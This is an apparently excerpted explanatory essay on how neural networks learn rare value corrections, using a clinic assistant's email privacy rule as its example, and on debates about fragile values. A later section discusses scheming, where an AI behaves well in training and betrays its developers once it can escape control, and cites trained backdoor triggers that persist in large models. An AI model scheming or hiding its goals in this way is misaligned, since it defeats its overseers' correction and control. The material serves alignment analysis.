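Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the networks' bias toward simple functions comes from using ReLU, and they search for alternatives automatically. Their search repeatedly trains networks with a candidate activation function, made of about 50 points joined by straight lines, and adjusts the function so that freshly trained networks do better on held-out data.

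The search barely improved image classification, and when it started from ReLU, it produced a smooth variant that developers already use widely. It helped more on other tasks. On 16 spreadsheet-style datasets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the learned functions closed the gap. Such data often contain abrupt changes, where a different entry in one column, such as the clinic's field for a shared account, changes the right answer. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned function reached high accuracy on new sums about ten times as fast.

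Teney and colleagues also made images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with both halves predicting the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and its accuracy from the photograph alone was no better than the 10 percent expected from guessing. A network with an activation function chosen to favour photographs used the photographs much more, but gradually returned to using the digits if trained long enough.

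To find that function, the researchers needed held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they had to know which feature they wanted and have clean labels for it. Some networks with learned activation functions also began to overfit after long training, unlike the ReLU networks. The experiments used small, simple networks, and a team that fine-tunes an existing language model can't easily replace its activation functions. For now, the work is more useful as evidence that the preference for simple functions can be adjusted than as a method for the clinic.

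### More examples, heavier weights and matched pairs

The data are easier to change. In the formula from Vasudeva and colleagues, a class's eigenvalue rises with its frequency, and counting each of its examples ten times in the loss has nearly the same effect on learning speed as collecting ten times as many. But a heavier weight amplifies random errors along with the signal, while new independent examples let the errors average out. Ten times as many comparisons reduce a typical random error of 0.4 to about 0.13.

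The table applies this to the third component of the example, again at t = 10, with the simplifying assumption that the eigenvalue rises exactly tenfold.

| Change | Eigenvalue | Typical random error | Retained share | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.034 |
| Ten times the weight | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.069 |
| Sixteen ratings per comparison | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
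| Ten times as many comparisons | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.012 |
| Ten times the weight and sixteen ratings | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.009 |

Better ratings alone hardly help, because training stops before the model has learned from them, and a heavier weight alone increases average error. Using both reduces the error by almost three quarters. The clinic would need the extra ratings only for letters to shared accounts, which are a small part of its data.

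Each rating could teach the model more if raters compared drafts written as matched pairs. A matched pair is two drafts to the same patient that are identical except that one names the diagnosis in the subject line. Because the drafts have the same length, tone and clarity, the raters' preference for long letters can't affect their choice. If naming the diagnosis carries a four-point penalty when the patient shares an account, raters should choose the safer draft 98 percent of the time. They should split evenly when the account is private, which teaches the model that the rule doesn't apply there. A hundred matched pairs for shared accounts contain as many relevant comparisons as about ten thousand ordinary pairs.

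Matched pairs solve the problem of frequency, but the model may represent two drafts that differ by three words almost identically. By the reasoning behind Im and Li's result, learning speed is proportional to the square of the distance between these two representations. If that distance is a tenth of the usual distance, learning is a hundred times slower, which cancels a hundredfold increase in frequency. A model that represents the distinction better would then help more than additional pairs.

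The pairs can also teach the model something unintended. If every safer draft has the subject line "Your appointment", the model may learn to use those words more often. Someone at the clinic also has to know about the correction before anyone can write pairs for it.

### Deciding which labels to trust

Developers can also leave the model and the examples as they are and remove the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this for a weak teacher. The teacher first answers questions with known answers, and a small network learns to predict whether each answer is right from the teacher's internal state at the end of it. The teacher then labels new questions without known answers, the network scores each label, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

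They measured each student's improvement over no training as a percentage of the improvement from training on correct labels. The original weak-to-strong experiments instead measured improvement over the teacher's accuracy. On general knowledge questions, students trained on filtered labels achieved 93 to 114 percent, compared with 12 to 91 percent for students trained on randomly selected labels from the same teachers. With filtered labels, the range was 89 to 93 percent on competition mathematics and 76 to 111 percent on chess puzzles. One chess student solved 44 percent of new puzzles after training on filtered labels and 40 percent after training on the same number of official solutions.

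Part of the reason is that some official solutions weren't the best moves. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, which changed about 5 percent of the labels, all four students did slightly worse. The choice of puzzles seems to matter too, though less consistently. With the official moves, the smallest and largest students still did better than students trained on an ordinary sample with official solutions, but the two in between did slightly worse.

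Filtering can also make repeated training useful. Uzunoğlu and colleagues had each student teach a larger one, with filtering at every step. The largest student solved 48 percent of the puzzles. Unlike the self-distillation chains, this one used a larger student in each round and trained a new filter on correct labels.

However, the filter tended to select easier puzzles, because the teacher is more often right about those. In one test, the researchers used a small set of correct labels to choose a cut-off that would keep the error rate below 10 percent, and the filter retained only 16 percent of the examples. A similar filter on the clinic's ratings would probably keep ordinary letters, on which raters agree, and discard many letters to patients with unusual circumstances. The remaining labels would be more accurate, but the rule would appear in an even smaller share of them.

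The method also needs known answers from a similar task. The filters worked on new questions in the same format but did much worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. All three subjects have checkable answers, but it is harder to check whether a letter respects a patient's wishes than to check a chess move.

### Stating the rule in words

The clinic could avoid most of these difficulties by writing its correction in the assistant's prompt: if the patient shares an email account, leave the diagnosis out of the subject line. The assistant can follow this instruction without further training, as it can a patient's stated preference, so the rule's eigenvalue in the ratings doesn't matter. The assistant still has to notice the field in the patient's record and connect it with the instruction.

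A language model can also use a written rule to label drafts for training. It can apply the rule to every relevant comparison, including those a tired rater would have mislabeled, and can generate any number of matched pairs. This makes the lesson more frequent and reduces its random error, the combination that did best in the table.

The danger is a systematic error in the rule itself. Suppose the rule is worded too strongly, so that the judge's labels contain a correction of size 0.4 when people want 0.2. A model that fits those labels fully has a squared error of 0.04 in this component, the same as a model that ignores the correction. More labels from the same judge would not reduce the error.

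Evidence from 2026 shows that such mistakes happen. The checklists that Mahmoud and colleagues studied favoured longer responses, and the model judge that rewarded variety in problem-solving underestimated how far variety had fallen. The reward models' errors on RMGAP also show that a model may not respond to a need even when it is stated. None of these experiments compared teaching the same narrow correction through a written rule with teaching it through ratings, so the advantage of writing it down is still an inference from how training works.

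The clinic would do best to check its feedback on shared accounts before trying to make the assistant learn from it faster. It could ask several people to judge the same matched pairs, look for disagreement, and correct the wording of the rule where their reasons differ from it. A heavier weight, a larger batch or a different optimizer would then help the assistant learn faster what the staff had agreed on. Without that check, any of these changes could make the assistant learn the raters' mistakes just as quickly.

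## Whether losing fine detail in values matters

A clinic whose assistant already writes good letters might decide not to spend staff time checking the feedback on a rule that affects one patient in fifty. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much harm the assistant does without the rule. Writers on AI risk have argued for years about a broader version of this question, which is how much harm an AI would do if it learned human values without their fine detail.

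### The claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human values reliably and in detail. To support this, he imagines minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might replay its single best experience forever. A mind that wants the feelings of discovery and love, but does not care whether they correspond to anything real, might live in a permanent illusion. A mind that cares about real discoveries but not about conscious experience might make them with nobody to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky is unsure whether that is possible. He claims that any one of several such omissions would make the future almost worthless, but not that every omission would.

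The argument assumes that some values are necessary for the worth of the others, so that losing one ruins the rest. It also assumes that something powerful will optimize the future for the remaining values, with nobody able to correct it later, and that the missing values won't come back by themselves. Yudkowsky thinks they wouldn't. He argues, for example, that human boredom is an accident of evolution, and that an efficient agent would explore only as much as helped it find a good option, then repeat that option. It would not see its lack of boredom as a mistake, because it would judge by the values it had.

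Yudkowsky does not object to a future full of strange beings whose goals people today could not understand. But he argues that a wonderfully strange future would have to come from values that favour one, and that those values are themselves human.

### A hundred units to divide

Suppose an AI scheduler has 100 units of staff time to divide between writing letters, x, and checking who can read them, y. Its learned value is 10√x, which leaves out checking, so it spends all 100 units on writing. In one version of the example, the true value is

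10√x + √y

The best division is about 99 units of writing to 1 of checking, which is worth 100.5. The scheduler's division is worth 100, so the omission costs about half a percent. In the other version, the true value is

10√x × min(1, y)

where min(1, y) is the smaller of 1 and y. Checking adds nothing after the first unit, but with no checking at all the letters are worthless. The best division is again 99 to 1, now worth 99.5, and the scheduler's division is worth nothing.

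| Writing / checking | Learned value | True value if checking adds √y | True value if checking is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 70.7 | 77.8 | 70.7 |
| 90 / 10 | 94.9 | 98.0 | 94.9 |
| 99 / 1 | 99.5 | 100.5 | 99.5 |
| 99.5 / 0.5 | 99.7 | 100.5 | 49.9 |
| 100 / 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

In the last column, the scheduler keeps improving until only one unit of checking is left. Removing that unit raises the learned value by half a point but destroys everything.

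Past data might not reveal the ruinous omission. If the clinic had always spent between 1 and 20 units on checking, min(1, y) would always have equalled 1, and the learned value would fit those records perfectly despite omitting that term. Over the same divisions, √y would have varied from 1 to 4.5, so its omission would be visible in the data even though it is harmless. A component's average size is therefore a poor guide to its importance under optimization.

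The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a recent comment in which Yudkowsky describes the danger in similar terms. Yudkowsky worries that some of an AI's learned values will roughly fit the training cases but be best satisfied by outcomes far from what people hoped for. He no longer expects an AI that has every human value except one or two.

However, the loss is total only if the omission is nearly total. Suppose the data include some divisions with too little checking, and the scheduler retains a share c of the component it was missing. Its learned value is then

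10√x × (1 − c + c · min(1, y))

This equals 100 × (1 − c) with no checking and 99.5 with one unit of checking, so the scheduler leaves a unit for checking as long as c is above about half a percent. A value that takes more work to satisfy needs a larger share. If the letters needed 36 units of checking to keep their full worth, and lost worth in proportion to any shortfall, a scheduler with a retained share of one tenth would do no checking, while one with a share of three tenths would do all 36 units.

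A model can therefore lose most of a correction and still follow it, if following it sacrifices little else. Keeping a diagnosis out of a subject line sacrifices almost nothing, so the model may still follow the clinic's rule even if it retains little of it. But if the letters in the training data never show what happens when the rule is broken, the model may retain none of the rule.

### What counts as a small mistake

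*Value is Fragile* concerns values that are slightly wrong, and people disagree about what "slightly" means. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that adding a minus sign to a description of human values is a tiny edit with the worst possible result. But small changes usually have small effects. For example, if a smooth, bowl-shaped function represents the values, slightly changing its parameters moves the best outcome only slightly.

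By the average disagreement over past divisions, the scheduler's omission of min(1, y) is no mistake at all. By the largest disagreement over all possible divisions, it is enormous. Only the second measure gives a guarantee. Let V be the true value and W the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If a is the best option according to V, and b is the best according to W, then

V(b) ≥ W(b) − ε ≥ W(a) − ε ≥ V(a) − 2ε

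Optimizing W therefore loses at most 2ε, however hard the system optimizes. Training doesn't guarantee this bound, because it lowers the average error on the feedback and can leave large errors in rare cases. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes this problem in image classifiers. A network can be right almost always, yet an adversary who searches with gradients can find images it gets wrong.

Two sets of values that seem close to a person might also lie far apart in a model's internal representation. Some researchers answer that machine learning is good at learning which things are alike, as image recognition shows. Others reply that nobody knows how to check whether a model's measure of similarity between values matches a person's.

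Katja Grace has objected, as Carlsmith notes in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. Each one deletes a whole value, which is a mistake people make when they write things down. Somebody describing a face in words might forget the nostrils, but a model that learned from photographs would rarely draw a face without them. This is a good reply to the idea that developers will leave out consciousness or boredom by oversight. It is weaker against the scheduler, which leaves the range of its data because it is looking for a maximum, while a model that draws typical faces stays within that range.

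The fragility argument also depends on how quickly AI systems gain power. If one takes control suddenly and keeps its values forever, any serious mistake in them is permanent. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people can correct them fast enough. Companies and political movements already pursue goals that most people don't share, and laws and social pressure more or less restrain them. Those restraints work partly because no company or government is stronger than all the others combined, whereas an advanced AI might be. People also can't easily correct a model that hides its goals.

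### When a goal leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of the scheduler's problem. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine pursues that goal as far as it can.

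If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible level. As long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the machine can reduce it slightly to gain a little more of something the goal includes. This is why the scheduler ends with no checking in both versions of the example.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem describes when leaving attributes out of a machine's goal is disastrous. The machine will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, however low, if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete goal if, roughly speaking, moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are enough to ensure this if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources falls towards zero as its amount grows, total benefit and total resource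 use are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the resources needed to add more of an attribute do not shrink towards zero.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. An even split gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 of each and no variety or well-being, for a total of 14.1. If it starts with high variety and well-being, the total rises for a while before it falls, so early results would look encouraging.

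The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for trained models. It covers attributes that are entirely missing from the goal, whereas training often leaves a small share of a component in place. It also assumes that the machine optimizes without end and that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. The last assumption fails when checking adds only √y, so the theorem doesn't imply a disaster in that version, where the loss from the lowest possible level of checking is half a percent.

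Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. One is to have the machine keep every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain on the stated goal is a real gain. If the scheduler started with 30 units each for writing and checking and had 40 to spare, it could raise writing to 70. In the version where checking is essential, the true value would rise from 54.8 to 83.7, which is safe but well short of 99.5. But the machine would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed.

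Alternatively, people could keep changing the goal. If the machine wastes nothing, and the goal always mentions the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use, small steps are sure to improve matters, as long as people update the goal before the world has changed too much. People can reach the best possible state by combining the two remedies, so that at each step the goal mentions the attributes that currently matter most and least by this measure, and the machine holds the others fixed.

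This requires people to know how much each attribute currently matters, including the ones they have left out so far.

### Systems that do not optimize hard

A scheduler that stopped as soon as its learned value reached 95 would leave almost ten units for checking, and both true values would be close to their best. Carlsmith makes a broader version of this point in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith grants that extreme optimization for slightly wrong long-term goals would probably leave a world with almost no value. But developers could instead aim for systems that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing power or resisting correction.

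Such a system needs a rule for actions instead of a picture of the ideal world, and Carlsmith argues that a rule can tolerate more error. For example, one AI might avoid lying because it cares about honesty, and another because it cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some unusual cases. The second AI is dangerous only if one of those cases actually arises and the difference is harmful. Two honest people may also disagree about strange hypothetical cases without either being untrustworthy.

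To explain when fine detail in values matters, Carlsmith uses the example of recognizing cats. A network can label new photographs of cats correctly with a rather inhuman concept of a cat, but it would probably need a much more exact concept to produce the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest person rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest possible sentence.

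The clinic's rule could work as a filter of this kind. The assistant would write several drafts and discard any with a diagnosis in the subject line. A slightly wrong concept of "diagnosis" would still catch most of the bad drafts. But if training also rewarded informative subject lines, the assistant might learn to write "Your chemotherapy appointment", which reveals the diagnosis without naming it. A filter can therefore tolerate errors only if training doesn't push the assistant to exploit them. Carlsmith discusses this problem under the name "nearest unblocked neighbor" and considers it one of the main difficulties for the approach.

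The rule's weight is also hard to set. If it is too low, other aims override the rule, and if it is too high, the system becomes too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is optimistic partly because AI systems had, by the time of writing, followed instructions well in new situations, and this optimism applies mainly to systems of intermediate ability. Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have motives nobody understands.

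### Whether models already have the right concepts

A model might also acquire fine detail without learning it from feedback. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, suggests that human values may be a natural abstraction, meaning a concept that many different learners would arrive at. Such a concept includes only the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The concept of a tree, for example, leaves out the positions of individual molecules. Networks trained only to predict their data often develop a simple internal representation of trees, and Wentworth gives a 70 percent chance that they would do the same for human values.

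Feedback would then only have to point the model to a concept it already had. Wentworth suggests that poor feedback might help. The feedback must be accurate enough to single out human values, but noisy enough that the model doesn't learn to predict the raters instead. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of noise that meets both conditions, and puts the chance of this whole approach working at about 10 percent. The model could still learn to predict the raters if they share a habit it can pick up, such as their liking for longer letters.

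Even if Wentworth is right, the concept would probably cover only what people have in common. It would leave out details like one patient's dislike of the word "battle", much as the concept of a tree leaves out the pattern of bark on a particular trunk. This route might recover a shared value like medical privacy, but it offers little to people with unusual values.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a reason to expect loss even when the data specify the right behaviour perfectly. They draw on singular learning theory, which describes how Bayesian inference chooses among the possible settings of a network. With n examples, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

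n × loss + λ × ln n

where λ measures the solution's complexity. A simple but less accurate solution therefore wins as long as

n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the accurate solution has a complexity 10 higher than the simpler one and a loss 0.01 lower. The simpler solution wins until there are about 9,100 examples. If the distinction matters in a tenth as many cases, the difference in loss is 0.001, and the simpler solution wins until there are about 117,000 examples.

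Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a shortcut that works on most inputs can be much simpler than the intended behaviour. Compressing a model to run on a phone may make this problem worse, since compression usually makes a model simpler but less accurate. The formula describes Bayesian inference, and gradient descent may behave differently. But they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which small transformers approached a simpler solution first and later moved to a more complex one, which is consistent with the formula.

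In terms of this formula, a suitable concept from pretraining would help by making the accurate solution less complex.

### Whether betrayal is too abrupt to learn

Some researchers see spectral bias as a protection against scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only because it expects this to help it pursue other goals later. A schemer might suddenly turn on its developers when it finds that it could escape human control. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that this is unlikely because networks are biased towards low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This is one of several arguments in the essay, which puts the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

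If the argument works, it also applies to many distinctions people want a network to learn. Under the clinic's rule, one field in a patient's record changes which subject line is right. A signed consent form makes the difference between surgery and assault, and sharing a secret may become harmless once its owner makes it public. In each case, a small change in the facts reverses the right action. A network that could not learn abrupt betrayal for this reason could not learn these distinctions either, so it would avoid scheming only because it was insensitive to much of ethics.

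Networks do learn abrupt distinctions when these help them fit the training data. A language model has to learn that the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and the models in the conditional misalignment experiments behaved well unless a question resembled their harmful training data. The bias can delay the learning of such distinctions but doesn't prevent it.

In a reply published with the essay, Carlsmith questions whether a schemer's behaviour changes in the relevant sense. The schemer pursues the same goal before and after the betrayal, and only its circumstances differ, so its behaviour could be described as consistent.

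The deeper problem is that nobody has defined frequency for such behaviour. AISafety.info presents Belrose and Pope's argument as an example of what we could gain from knowing a network's biases. In the article's discussion, one participant objects that it is unclear how to build high-level concepts out of low-frequency pieces, or how to tell whether the result is low-frequency. The same participant finds it about as vague to claim that a goal-maximizing mind would be simple to describe.

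Frequency depends on how the learner represents its inputs, as shown by the study in which networks learned a chosen frequency first. Suppose a model already has a prominent yes-or-no feature for "nobody can stop me now". A switch that depends only on this feature is a main effect, whereas the clinic's rule depends on three features at once. Measured in terms of the model's features, the trigger for a betrayal could be smoother than a rule about email.

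Experiments would be more informative than the general argument, but they are hard to interpret. Evan Hubinger, who also replied to the essay, cites work in which researchers trained language models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Further training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Another participant answered that this shows how persistent such behaviour can be when it is deliberately trained, but gives very little evidence about whether it would arise by itself.

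### What people owe to unusual values

So far, we have judged the harm of losing a value by what an optimizer does without it. But people may also have a claim to having their values preserved, even when losing them would not lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith draws an awkward consequence from the fragility argument. If any small difference in values ruins an optimized future, then most people's ideal futures are worthless to one another. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a happy life inside a simulation, both of which Yudkowsky calls worthless. People who want to maximize happiness and people who want only to minimize suffering agree about most everyday cases, but at the extreme the first group wants as much bliss as possible and the second might prefer that nothing existed.

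Carlsmith doesn't accept that people are this badly matched, and thinks many of them would choose futures far better than worthless. Still, if small differences in values are enough to make a future worthless, a system that optimizes hard for the majority's values could leave a minority with nothing it cares about. An AI with somewhat imperfect values might be tolerable, though, if people can live well under values that differ from their own. Someone who thinks that differences between people are harmless but that AI mistakes of the same size are disastrous has to explain why. One possible explanation is that AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

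Personal projects are the easiest unusual values to protect. If a woman wants to spend her last healthy year recording her grandmother's songs, nobody else has to share that aim, and a note in her record is enough for an assistant to schedule her treatment around the recordings. She is owed a system that responds to her stated wishes. Losing such values from a model's parameters does most harm when the system acts for people without consulting them.

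Minority moral views are harder to accommodate because they concern how everyone should act. Someone who thinks it is wrong to eat animals wants other people to stop too, and no personal setting, such as one for vegetarian recipes, can satisfy that. A society can't act on every such view at once, but some of them may be right. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals 2,000 years ago, and argues that it would be a tragedy for any modern society to do the same. Since training amplifies majority preferences, widely used assistants could make it harder for a minority's arguments to reach people who might accept them. An assistant can keep those arguments available by stating them accurately, which is much less demanding than acting on them.

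A low average weight is no reason to discard corrections that came from hard experience. They may be rare in the data because they work. The clinic might have adopted its subject-line rule after a man learned of his wife's cancer from their shared inbox. Few people would think of such a rule in advance, and most of the staff may never have heard why it exists. If the rule works, such incidents stop, and the clinic's records contain no further evidence that it is needed.

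There is also a good case for letting some values go. Some are prejudices, and others are momentary slips that look like convictions. Moral progress consists partly of losing values. For example, few people today would want an AI to preserve all of the Romans' views on slavery.

Evolutionary debunking arguments hold, roughly, that people have many of their moral beliefs because those beliefs helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not the beliefs were true. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad observe that these arguments support drastic revisions to human values. They treat the arguments as a test for alignment methods, since an AI that abandoned its values on hearing one would probably be vulnerable to other failures.

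Others deny that values need this kind of support. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, *What is human morals and metamorals?*, one reader asks whether human morality is really better than that of an imaginary species that prizes hierarchy and duels to the death. Another answers that it is better in the sense that it is ours. By that reasoning, each minority has as much reason to keep its own values as the majority does.

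None of these arguments supports letting training determine which details of human values survive, because training tends to preserve whatever is easy to fit, whether it is wise or foolish. A person who gives up a prejudice after hearing a good argument has a reason for the change and can return to the old view if the argument turns out to be wrong. Users of a model that never learned a value cannot examine a reason for its absence or restore it in this way.

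The clinic could keep a written list of its unusual rules, with the incident or request behind each one, and review it every year. If all its patients eventually had private accounts, the staff could read why the subject-line rule existed and agree to drop it.
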